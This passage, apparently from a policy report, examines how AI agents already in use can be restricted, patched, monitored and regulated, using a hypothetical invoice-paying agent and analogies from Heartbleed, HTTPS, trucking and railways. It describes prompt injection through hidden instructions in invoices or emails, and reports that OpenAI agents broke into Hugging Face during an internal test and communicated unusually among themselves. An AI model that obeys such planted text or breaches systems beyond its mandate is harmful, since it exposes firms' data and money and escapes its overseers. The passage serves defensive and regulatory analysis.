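The main reply is that developers will use partial restrictions more readily because they cost less than a shutdown. In the earlier example, a fault did $200 million of harm in a month and withdrawal cost $400 million, so withdrawal was the wrong choice. Suppose that blocking only payments to new accounts costs $30 million and would prevent $160 million of harm if nobody got around it. If users restore the function often enough to cause half of that harm anyway, the block still prevents $80 million, a net gain of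 $50 million. It is worthwhile if it prevents more than $30 million of harm, or 15% of the original $200 million.

Withdrawing an agent can be the better choice if it is easy to replace. When withdrawal cost only $50 million in that example, it gained $150 million, while the payment block would gain at most $130 million. Partial restrictions are therefore most valuable for agents that people have come to depend on.

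Developers may also delay a shutdown when they would not delay a smaller measure. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them. They worry that companies will hesitate more once many products depend on a model. They therefore suggest a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutdown.

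Some evidence suggests that businesses do intervene after release. In a 2026 survey by Sinch, which sells communications software and has a commercial interest in the subject, 74% of organisations had shut down or rolled back an AI agent that dealt with customers. The rate was 81% among those that described their safeguards as fully mature, perhaps because they noticed more faults or ran more agents. According to CX Dive, nearly a third of organisations gave exposure of customer data as the leading cause, and 16% cited being unable to find out what had gone wrong. The survey combines partial rollbacks with complete shutdowns, so it does not show that businesses prefer the milder measure.

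A restriction that is easy to apply could also tempt a developer to leave a dangerous agent running. Another scenario in O'Brien and colleagues' paper shows how to guard against this. When a model begins to give strange answers, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except approved customers. They still get strange answers, so the security team shuts the model down without waiting for senior managers. Similarly, the developer of the invoice agent could check each day whether forged payments had fallen after the restriction, and switch off all payments if they had not.

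## How old software has been secured after release

A fix protects a downloaded model only if whoever holds the copy installs it. Makers of ordinary software have faced this problem for decades, and researchers have measured how many users install security fixes and how long they take. There are three ways to secure software that people already use:

- Patching replaces the faulty code with a corrected version.
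- A compensating control protects a system that nobody can fix, or that nobody has fixed yet, for example by filtering its network traffic.
- Retirement ends the software's use, usually through a deadline after which its maker stops supplying fixes or other systems stop accepting it.

All three were available before the WannaCry attack of 12 May 2017. WannaCry, a program that spread by itself and locked people's files for ransom, infected more than 200,000 Windows computers and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw it used 59 days earlier. Organisations that couldn't install the patch could have switched off the outdated file-sharing protocol that contained the flaw. Microsoft had also stopped supporting one affected system, Windows XP, in 2014, but so many people still used it that the company issued an emergency patch for it after the attack began.

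### How quickly people patched Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, software that many websites use to encrypt their connections. It let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and the private key that proves the site's identity. The OpenSSL project disclosed the flaw and released a patch on 7 April 2014.

For *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues scanned the internet repeatedly to track what happened next. All but five of the 100 most popular websites were safe within a day. Among the million most popular, 11.5% of those with encrypted connections were still vulnerable on 9 April and 3.1% on 4 June. Nearly all of that improvement came in the first two weeks. Attackers made their first attempts less than 24 hours after the disclosure.

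Some of the remaining operators may not have known they had a problem. Three weeks after the disclosure, the researchers began contacting them in two waves, so that the second group could serve as a comparison for the first. Notification increased patching by 47%.

A few companies also had a large effect. Ten networks, most belonging to hosting or cloud companies, contained over half the vulnerable servers. When several of these companies patched their machines on 22 and 23 April, the share of encrypted web servers that were vulnerable fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day.

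The patch couldn't undo earlier thefts, so operators also needed new private keys and certificates, the files used to verify a site's identity. Only 10% of the sites still vulnerable on 9 April replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. Fortune (2015) reported that a survey a year later by Venafi, a security company, found that only 15% of more than 600,000 hosts at large companies had completed the whole clean-up. Similarly, if a flaw in the invoice agent exposed a firm's bank login, a thief could keep using the login after the firm had patched the agent.

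### A model of the unpatched share

A simple formula estimates the share of users who remain unpatched after t days:

u(t) = f + (1 − f) × 2^(−t/h)

Here f is the share of firms that never patch, and h is the half-life, the number of days in which half of the remaining future patchers install the fix. Suppose f is 10% and h is 30 days for the 1,000 firms that run their own copies of the invoice agent. After 90 days, or three half-lives, one eighth of the other 90% have not yet patched. Together with the 10% that never will, about 21% of the firms, or some 210, are still exposed. After 59 days, the time between the release of Microsoft's patch and the WannaCry attack, about a third would still be exposed.

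Data on Heartbleed allow a rough fit of the formula. Help Net Security's *A month after Heartbleed, many servers are still vulnerable* reports that Rob Graham of the security firm Errata Security found more than 600,000 vulnerable systems soon after the disclosure and about 300,000 a month later. Constantin (2014) reported that only about 9,000 more servers became safe in the second month. In the formula, the number of new patches shrinks by the same factor each month. Here that factor was about 9,000/300,000, or 3%, which implies a half-life of about six days. Patching would then end after about 309,000 servers, so f, the share never patched, is about 48%.

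Other scans suggest that fewer servers stayed vulnerable. Durumeric and colleagues' figures for the whole internet imply that about 32% of the servers vulnerable on 9 April were still vulnerable eight weeks later. For the million most popular sites, the share was 27%. Kudelski Security (2014) counted 1.76 million vulnerable machines on 10 April and 1.47 million three days later, which fits a half-life of about a week if a third are never patched. The half-life is better established than f, the share never patched, because the scans disagree even about how many machines were vulnerable at the start, and Graham suspected that some networks had blocked his second scan.

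The table applies different values to the 1,000 firms, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Assumption | Unpatched after 30 days | After 90 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 10%, h = 30 days | 550 | 210 | 100 |
| f = 10%, h = 7 days | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| f = 32%, h = 7 days (similar to Heartbleed) | 350 | 320 | 320 |

Faster patching matters most in the first weeks. After that, nearly all the risk comes from firms that never patch. Even in the first row, the 100 firms that never patch account for almost half the days of exposure in the first year.

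The formula also assumes that firms decide separately. With f at a third and a half-life of a week, it predicts that about 3.1% of encrypted web servers would have been vulnerable on 22 April 2014. The actual figure fell from 4.6% that afternoon to 2.6% a day later because a few hosting companies patched thousands of machines together.

### AI servers that nobody updates

Heartbleed had unusual publicity, and many affected sites had professional staff. Some evidence about self-run AI is much worse. Ollama is free software for running open-weight models on a personal computer or a rented server. Xu, Li and colleagues (*Ollama in the Wild*, 2026) scanned the internet daily for a year, until February 2026, and on an average day found about 13,000 Ollama servers that anyone could reach.

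For each of five security flaws, the researchers tracked servers running versions older than the fix. Depending on the flaw, only 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded by the end of the study, while 30% to 65% had disappeared.

Totals for all servers were a misleading measure of progress. The share with a flaw that could expose access tokens, which work like passwords, fell from 55% to 24% in seven months. If f were zero, that would suggest a half-life of less than six months. But most of the fall occurred because old servers disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software. The half-life formula describes a fixed group of users, so it gives the wrong answer when the group changes. For another flaw, the vulnerable share rose from 7.9% to 9.3%, mainly because a version from 2024 remained the most common throughout the year.

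A typical business is probably more likely to upgrade than these rates suggest. Xu and colleagues identified servers by their internet addresses, so a server that upgraded and changed its address would count as gone. They also saw only servers reachable from the public internet, whose operators are probably less careful than average. A firm that keeps its invoice agent behind a firewall might be more likely to upgrade it.

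Ollama runs models, which may or may not be part of an agent, but exposed agents are also common. OpenClaw is a popular open-source agent that people run on their own machines. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports that around 500,000 copies were reachable from the internet in late March 2026, and that more than 15,000 of them were open to known attacks.

Hosted agents avoid this problem unless customers pin a version, which means they keep using a fixed model so that its behaviour doesn't change after testing. These customers miss later fixes, but the developer can still set a date for retiring the old version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

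A downloaded copy of an agent can end up like an old home router that still works but gets no updates. The employee who installed it may have left the firm, and the developer may no longer exist. A retirement date has no effect on such a copy unless the firm acts on the date or another company stops accepting the agent's requests.

Even when the developer can't help, hosting and cloud companies can warn their customers about exposed servers. Ten of these providers accounted for 47% of the Ollama observations. Ollama's makers could also change its defaults. The software has no built-in login, and the standard instructions for its official Docker package, a common way to install it on servers, open it to every network connection. A safer default would mainly protect new installations, but so many servers come and go that new installations would soon be the majority.

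### How websites moved to HTTPS

The spread of HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, shows that people can secure an old technology without replacing it. Durumeric and colleagues reported that 45% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS in April 2014. Google's Chrome browser loaded fewer than half of pages over HTTPS in 2015 and about 95% by 2020, according to Google.

Several changes drove this growth:

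- Cheaper defaults: from late 2015, the non-profit Let's Encrypt issued free certificates, with software that could install and renew them automatically. Many hosting companies then switched HTTPS on for their customers.
- Browser pressure: in 2017 Chrome began to mark unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "Not secure". In July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages.
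- Mandates: in June 2015 the US government told federal agencies to move their public websites to HTTPS by the end of 2016.

These measures overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Free certificates made it easy for site owners to switch to HTTPS, and the browser label gave them a reason to do so. The federal order directly affected only government sites.

Browser makers could put pressure on site owners they had never heard of, because visitors needed a browser to reach the sites. Banks are in a similar position with payment agents. A bank could first warn firms whose agents lack a current fix, then limit those agents' payments, and finally refuse the payments altogether. It would need a reliable way to identify the agent and version behind each request. The warning stage would give firms time to adapt, but it would also give forgers more time to act.

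### Gateways and permission limits

A firm can protect an unpatched agent by controlling what reaches it and what it can do. A gateway is software between the agent and its tools that checks each request and can refuse it. Permission limits restrict what the agent's login allows. For example, a gateway could let the invoice agent pay only accounts that an employee has confirmed by telephone. If the agent tried to pay a forged invoice, the gateway would block the transfer to the unconfirmed account.

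Such controls can also protect users while they wait for a fix. *Talos* (2017), a study of temporary security workarounds, found that developers took an average of about six weeks to release a patch after a flaw became public. A workaround isn't always easier than a patch, however. Operators could avoid Heartbleed by disabling the faulty feature, but that meant rebuilding OpenSSL, which was probably more work than updating it.

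For agents, what a filter blocks can matter more than how well it is built. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to private data, reads material from strangers and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can then hide instructions in an email or document that make the agent send the private data out. The invoice agent has all three, since it can see supplier records, reads incoming invoices and sends emails. If the gateway lets it email only known suppliers, hidden instructions can no longer make it send the records directly to a forger.

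General-purpose agents are harder to restrict. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), OpenClaw can install new skills or change its own code, and it needs account logins, local files and outside plugins to do its work. Permission limits therefore have to cover both what the agent may install and which accounts it may use. Limits that block too much would keep the agent from doing the work people use it for.

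The gateway can itself be a weak point. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories about OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. More than a quarter concerned the connection to its built-in gateway. An attacker who controls that gateway can reach every component it connects. A separate gateway with fewer functions should be easier to secure, but it will still need patches.

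Two controls also give less protection than they seem to if the same event can defeat both. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes how a US bomber carrying two nuclear bombs broke up over North Carolina in 1961. The accident defeated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and only the last prevented a detonation. If a gateway uses the invoice agent's own model to check whether an invoice looks genuine, one good forgery may get past both. A fixed list of approved accounts doesn't have this weakness, though a forger could still try to get an account onto the list.

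### Why a model's fault may have no exact patch

The Heartbleed patch added one check to OpenSSL, which made the server discard any message whose stated length was greater than its actual length. Programmers could see why this worked, and the rest of the code stayed the same.

Heartbleed could be fixed by correcting a few lines of code, but a model that accepts forged invoices usually can't be fixed this way. Its developer can train it to reject more of them, but it may then also reject genuine invoices or perform differently on other tasks. Output classifiers and unlearning aren't exact fixes either. Users therefore have a better reason to refuse a model update than they had to refuse the Heartbleed patch.

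It is also harder to tell whether the fix has worked. Suppose training cuts a forged invoice's chance of success from 30% to 3%. A forger who sends 40 invoices still has about a 70% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. For behavioural faults, the half-life formula therefore has the same limitation as a recall's completion rate, because it tracks who has installed an update without measuring whether they are safe.

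The analogy with software works better for the harness, tools and credentials, which contain ordinary code and settings. Only 11 of the 470 OpenClaw advisories concerned the text the model reads, where attackers can plant instructions. The true share may be higher, since researchers may find a coding error easier to report than a model's tendency to treat forged text as genuine. Still, hundreds of the recorded flaws in this popular agent were in parts that programmers know how to repair.

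Programmers can also add the same fix to several versions of a program. After a 2026 audit, OpenClaw's makers added the fixes to both the newest version and a long-term-support version for users who want fewer changes, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). An AI developer would have to retrain and test each old model separately, which makes long-term support much more expensive.

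### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which is taking effect in stages, makes manufacturers responsible for the security of connected devices and software after sale. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw they know attackers are exploiting. They must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The duty to address flaws starts on 11 December 2027. Until then, the Act doesn't strictly require manufacturers to repair the flaws they report, as Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) points out.

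From December 2027, manufacturers must deal with vulnerabilities without delay, in proportion to the risk. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) explain that this can mean issuing a patch, a workaround or advice on disabling a feature. Products should normally install security updates automatically and let users opt out. The exceptions include products intended for professional networks, where an automatic update could disrupt operations. The manufacturer isn't responsible if a user fails to install an update. In exceptional cases, the manufacturer may have to recall a product it cannot make safe.

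Under the law the European Union adopted in 2024, these duties last for a support period of at least five years, or less if people are likely to use the product for less time. Manufacturers should choose a longer period for products with longer lives, and must keep each security update available for at least ten years, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Ten years is a long time for an AI agent, whose underlying model may be obsolete within one or two.

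Whether the Act reaches an agent depends largely on how a company supplies it. Commission guidance from July 2026 says that the Act covers software that users install, but generally not software that they merely access remotely, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports. For the 10,000 firms with the invoice agent, the likely result is:

| Firms | Does the Act cover the agent? |
|---|---|
| 7,000 using the developer's hosted agent | Generally not, if they use it through a browser. A separate EU directive covers the security of larger cloud providers |
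| 2,000 using it inside an accounting product | Yes, if the vendor supplies the product for installation. The other company's hosted model probably falls outside |
| 1,000 running downloaded weights | Probably not, if the developer released the model as free and open-source software and earns nothing from it. A firm that builds an agent only for itself isn't supplying a product |

The Act would therefore do little for the 1,000 firms most likely to miss a fix. Just hosting a free model on a public download site doesn't count as supplying it commercially either. The Act defines "software" as computer code, which clearly includes the harness but may not include a file of weights.

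Behavioural faults fit the Act less well than coding errors. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which could include an agent's tendency to obey instructions hidden in an invoice. If an agent misplaces a decimal point with no attacker involved, that fault would probably not qualify. The Act also requires manufacturers to supply security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible, but retraining a model may change both at once.

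Most agents now in use will also be exempt from the duty to patch. According to Addleshaw Goddard, products that reach the market before 11 December 2027 generally come under the Act only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although the reporting duty applies to products of any age. An ordinary security update doesn't usually count as a substantial modification, but one that adds unforeseen risks or a new purpose can. If a vendor gave its old invoice agent a new model and let it negotiate contracts, the agent could come under the full rules. A vendor that wanted to avoid those rules would have a reason to leave its old agents unchanged.

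## Mandatory monitoring of agents already in use

A developer can fix or restrict an agent only after someone notices a problem. As of late 2026, the main AI laws don't require anyone to monitor an ordinary commercial agent.

### Four places to watch an agent

Four parties can watch the invoice agent, and each holds a different part of the record.

| Who monitors | What they can observe | What they usually miss |
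|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text going into and out of the model, for thousands of customers | Whether the bank made the payment, and anything a downloaded copy does |
| Deployer | Settings, tool calls, approvals and results inside its own firm | Why the model proposed a step, and the same fault at other firms |
| Services the agent contacts, such as a bank | The requests that reach them and the login behind each one | Which invoice led to a request, and often whether an agent or a person sent it |
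| Regulator | Reports and records that the others hand over | Whatever the others overlook or keep to themselves |

Suppose a forger sends the same invoice to 300 firms. Each firm has a record of one payment to a new account, which looks ordinary. The bank that holds the forger's account could notice 300 new payers in a week, and the model provider could find 300 nearly identical invoices if it searched for them. The regulator would not know about the fraud until a firm, the bank or the provider reported it.

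Nearly all the leading agents run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the three companies that develop them are well placed to spot a fault that affects many firms. But they can see little of what happens in outside tools. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report from an international meeting in Singapore, conclude that no single party can make agents safe and reliable, because responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects.

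### How much monitoring exists

The 2025 AI Agent Index gives a baseline. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used general-purpose agents as they stood on 31 December 2025.

| Feature | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit | 12 |
| Detailed records of actions, with the model's reasoning visible | 10 |
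| Stable identifiers that websites can check | 7 |
| Web traffic that resembles a person using the Chrome browser | 6 |
| Cryptographically signed requests | 1 |

Four autonomous agents had no documented stop option. On some business platforms, a firm can only stop all its agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. To stop one faulty invoice agent, it would also have to stop the agents answering its customers.

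These counts come from public documents and correspondence, and the researchers did not test the agents. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. Some agents may therefore have controls that nobody has described publicly, although an undocumented stop button is little use to a deployer in an emergency. The index also leaves out specialised products, such as agents that only pay invoices.

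Many deployers don't know which agents they have. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals. In the previous year, 82% had discovered agents they hadn't known about, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents, so at least half of all respondents were highly confident despite having found an unknown agent.

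Only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them. An agent that nobody retires can keep its logins after its project ends. Monitoring was mostly periodic, and only 11% automatically blocked actions that exceeded an agent's permitted scope.

Token Security, which sells software for finding and managing agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The Cloud Security Alliance claimed in its press release headline that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, which goes further than the answers support. Respondents had already found these agents, so they were no longer unknown, and firms that search harder will find more. The survey is good evidence that inventories are often incomplete, but it doesn't reliably measure how many agents are missing from them.

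### Adding monitoring to a running agent

A firm has to find its agents before it can monitor them. It can look for programs that contact a model provider, bills for model use, and employee logins that are active through the night. It can then build a register of each agent's purpose, owner, tools and logins. This search may miss an agent inside a purchased product, so the firm also has to ask its suppliers whether their products contain agents.

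A public register would let regulators warn deployers about a fault. The EU is setting one up for high-risk AI systems, and public authorities will have to check that a system is registered before using it. A register would help regulators warn the 1,000 firms that downloaded the invoice agent's weights only if those firms signed up, and the most careless firms are the least likely to do so.

Agents also need identifiers. If an agent that pays a firm's invoices uses an employee's password, the bank can't tell the agent's payments from the employee's. Giving the agent its own login solves this, and the firm and its bank can usually set one up without the developer. On the web, programs identify themselves with a short label sent with each request. Anyone can copy such a label, so some developers also publish the internet addresses their agents use, which websites can check requests against.

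Signed requests are harder to fake. In the AI Agent Index, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent used them. The method has three steps:

1. The developer creates two matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other.
2. The agent's server uses the secret key to compute a signature for each request it sends.
3. The website checks the signature with the published key. The check fails if someone has altered the signed parts of the request or used a different secret key.

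The developer of the invoice agent could add signatures for its 7,000 hosted firms in one update. The accounting vendor would have to add them for its 2,000 customers, and each firm with a downloaded copy would need its own keys and someone to vouch for them. A signature proves only who sent a request, so an agent that accepts a forged invoice would still send a correctly signed payment to the forger.

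Developers may have reason not to identify their agents, since a website can block an agent it recognises. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser agent did not identify itself. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works like a human assistant. Unless banks and websites insist on identifiers, developers who identify their agents could have more requests blocked than competitors who don't.

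Activity logs are easiest to add in the harness or in a gateway. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a log that runs from the source data through the agent's inference, decision and action to the effect, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. For the invoice agent, such a log would also show which supplier record the agent consulted and whether the bank confirmed the payment. The firm should keep the log where the agent can't change or delete it. The log will only cover payments made after the firm installs it, so the firm can't use it to investigate last year's.

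Incident reports require less new software, but someone has to define what counts as an incident, who must report it and how soon.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act covers agents as "AI systems", a term that includes systems with varying levels of autonomy. Most of its monitoring duties apply only to high-risk uses.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of high-risk systems must monitor the systems' operation, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and assign competent people to oversee the systems. A deployer that has reason to think a system is dangerous must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities.

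According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers must collect data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which would matter if one company's purchasing agent negotiated with another's sales agent. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish a template for the required monitoring plans.

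According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of when they or the deployer become aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Authorities must then take appropriate measures within seven days.

Article 73 also bars a provider from investigating in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause, unless it tells the authorities first. This could conflict with a quick repair, so a developer that wants to replace a faulty hosted model the same day should save a copy of the old one and notify the authorities before making any changes.

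These duties have little effect yet because EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 26, which will start in December 2027 at the earliest, according to *Article 113*. Articles 72 and 73 formally took effect in August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk are not yet in effect.

#### The exemption for systems already in use

An exemption for older systems matters more than the delay. Under the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* page, the Act will not apply to high-risk systems already in use when the new rules start unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. According to the law's preamble, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 111* page, the exemption is meant to avoid disrupting the market and let people keep using their systems.

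The EU has therefore chosen not to require retrofits for most private high-risk agents in use by the deadline. If 10,000 firms are using a hiring agent by November 2027 and its design does not change significantly, the Act will not require any of them to add logs. The exemption protects firms that depend on the agent, but it also lets the agent stay in use without the monitoring that could show whether depending on it is safe.

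The Act is stricter with older general-purpose models. Providers that released them before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

#### Laws that cover models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the EU code of practice sets out how. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that providers who sign the code agree, throughout a model's life, to track, document and report such incidents without undue delay and to correct the cause. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission accepts the code as a way to show compliance.

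California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for reporting.

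| Rule | Who has the duty | Does it cover agents? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers | Yes, for high-risk uses |
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of AI systems | Yes, for high-risk uses |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Providers of the most capable models | Only through the model |
| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Only through the model |
| RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Only through the model |

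The last three rules can still cover a serious incident involving an agent if one of these models caused it, but they place no duty on a firm that only builds or uses an agent. The hypothetical invoice agent falls outside the rules because paying invoices is not a high-risk use, and many small thefts would probably not count as a serious incident for its model's developer.

#### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

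Even a company with a reporting duty may not know when it applies. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) points out that the AI Act's duties for models begin when a company puts a model on the market, so they may not cover an unreleased test model.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) says OpenAI may have reported more than the Act requires. In another case, known as RubyGems, OpenAI filed no formal report, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv notes that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be to be reportable.

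Regulators can also ask for information without waiting for a report. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to enforce these rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received requests, according to 虎嗅网.

Monitoring helps only if someone acts on what it finds. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI's team noticed unusual communication among its agents in May but let training continue. A duty to report only "serious" incidents would probably not have covered that warning, because nothing serious had happened yet. A legal duty also does not guarantee a complete record, since hospitals and manufacturers often fail to report injuries from medical devices.

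### Electronic logs in US trucks

Trucking shows what can happen when a government adds monitoring to an industry that already depends on working without it. US truck drivers may generally drive at most 11 hours in a shift. Many used to record their hours on paper, which made cheating easy. Since December 2017, most have had to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records when the truck moves. The regulator predicted that the devices would save 26 lives and prevent 562 injuries a year.

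An early study, *Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (Hickman et al., 2014), found that trucks with electronic recorders had a crash rate 11.7% lower than trucks without them. But the companies in the study had chosen to install the recorders, and such companies may also hire better drivers or maintain their trucks more carefully.

*Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) compares small trucking carriers that were required to install electronic logs with large carriers, most of which already had them. After the mandate, the small carriers broke the limits on driving hours much less often. Their crashes did not fall, however, and inspectors cited their drivers more often for unsafe driving such as speeding. The likely reason is that drivers who could no longer exceed the limits tried to cover the same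 distance in less time.

The logs made drivers obey the rule they tracked but did not remove the pressure that had led drivers to break it. A law requiring a recorded human approval for every payment could have the same result if staff got no extra time to read the invoices. To find out whether monitoring works, a regulator should therefore measure the money lost to forgers as well as check whether firms keep logs.

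The truck study is a weaker argument against using logs as evidence than against using them for prevention. Electronic records can help investigators reconstruct a crash even if they don't prevent it, just as an agent's log can help a firm trace faulty payments.

### Positive train control

Positive train control automatically brakes a train if the driver is about to pass a stop signal or take a curve too fast. Congress required it on many US railway lines in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people. It intervenes as well as monitors, but its rollout shows how long a safety retrofit can take when many companies must coordinate.

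As the original deadline at the end of 2015 approached, railways warned that they would have to suspend much of their freight and passenger traffic if Congress enforced it. Congress extended the deadline to 2018, with a further two years for railways that met certain conditions. The system was not operating on all the required lines until the end of 2020. Before then, two derailments that the system could have prevented killed 11 people, in Philadelphia in 2015 and near DuPont, Washington, in 2017.

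The cost was also high. In 2010, the Federal Railroad Administration estimated it at between $9.5 billion and $13.2 billion over 20 years, about 20 times the expected safety benefits. Even if such estimates value preventing deaths at far less than many people would pay, as supporters could argue, the same money might have saved more lives elsewhere, for example at level crossings.

Monitoring a hosted agent should cost much less than the railways' systems, which required equipment on thousands of locomotives and along nearly 58,000 miles of track. The two cases are more alike in their need for common standards. Locomotives often run on other companies' lines, so the railways' systems had to work together. Signed agent requests similarly require developers, software vendors and banks to agree on a format, and any of them can delay the others.

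The railways could also argue for delay because the public depended on them. A government that plans to require monitoring of agents would do better to set the deadline while customers can still manage without the agents, or to prepare a milder penalty than shutting the service down, such as a cap on payments.

### The false-alarm problem

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose agents take 1 million actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it would flag about 1,000 harmless actions and 9 harmful ones.

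| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |
| Alarms | 9 | About 1,000 | About 1,009 |
| No alarm | 1 | About 998,990 | About 998,991 |

About 111 alarms are false for every real one. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes 84 hours a day, or the full working day of about 11 people.

The monitor is still far better than checking at random. If the same staff examined 1,009 randomly chosen actions a day, they would find a harmful one about every 99 days. Whether finding nine a day justifies the work depends on how much harm each would do. At €10 per check, finding one harmful action costs about €1,120, which is worth paying to stop a €50,000 payment to a forger but not to stop an order for the wrong printer paper.

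The simplest improvement is to monitor a smaller set of riskier actions. Suppose 10,000 of the million actions are payments to recently changed accounts, and they include eight of the ten harmful actions. With the same error rates, the monitor would raise about 17 alarms a day, seven of them real. One person could check them properly in an hour and a half. But the other two harmful actions would go unmonitored.

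A second check can also reduce the number of false alarms that reach staff. If it passes on 90% of the real alarms but only 2% of the false ones, staff receive about 28 alarms a day, eight of them real. As with gateways, this works only if the two checks fail for different reasons.

The proportion of real alarms also rises with the number of attacks. If a new forgery technique produced 1,000 harmful actions a day, the original monitor would raise about 1,900 alarms, 900 of them real. The rise from 1,009 alarms to 1,900 would be a useful warning even if nobody had time to check them all. Regulators could learn more from daily alarm totals than from individual alarms.

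### Privacy

Monitoring an agent also means monitoring the people it works for and deals with. An invoice agent's log contains suppliers' bank details and shows how quickly each employee approves payments. A personal assistant's log could contain medical appointments, private messages and arguments with a spouse. If a government required model providers to keep all these logs, hackers, employers and police would want to search them.

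Trucking shows that this worry is realistic. Karen Levy's *Data Driven* (2022) describes how companies use the technology that records drivers' hours to monitor other aspects of their performance. A truckers' association challenged the rule requiring this technology as an unconstitutional search. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2016, relying on the fact that the government has long regulated trucking closely. Most people who use an AI personal assistant have never accepted that kind of supervision, so the court's reasoning would not easily apply to them.

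The best reply to privacy objections is to collect less data. The truck rule limits location data to an accuracy of about a mile, or ten miles when the driver uses the truck privately. An agent's log could likewise record when the agent sent an email and with whose permission, but leave out the text. Deployers could keep the details for a fixed period and give them to a regulator only after an incident. Article 26 already makes its six-month minimum for keeping logs subject to data-protection law, and it requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system at work.

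Leaving details out of logs makes some faults harder to find. If the logs omit account numbers, nobody can tell from them that 300 firms have started paying the same forger. The firms could send a trusted body a coded version of each new account number, made with a secret key so that outsiders could not recover the original. The body could spot the match and warn all 300 firms without learning which invoices they had paid or why.

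A similar code would do little for a personal assistant that gives bad medical advice, because the harm comes from what it says. Someone would have to read at least some conversations to find it. Users could volunteer theirs, as patients do in medical studies, but those with the most sensitive conversations would be the least likely to do so. A legal duty to monitor is therefore easier to defend for agents that move money between businesses than for agents that people confide in.

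## What medical-device surveillance finds after approval

Most monitoring duties for AI agents are too new to have a track record. US medical device manufacturers, however, have had to report injuries since the 1980s, and researchers have measured how much those reports miss. Postmarket surveillance is the systematic collection of safety data after a product is approved or sold. It showed that a hip implant design was dangerous when individual reports had not settled the question, but regulators and the manufacturer were slow to act.

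### From an injury to a safety warning

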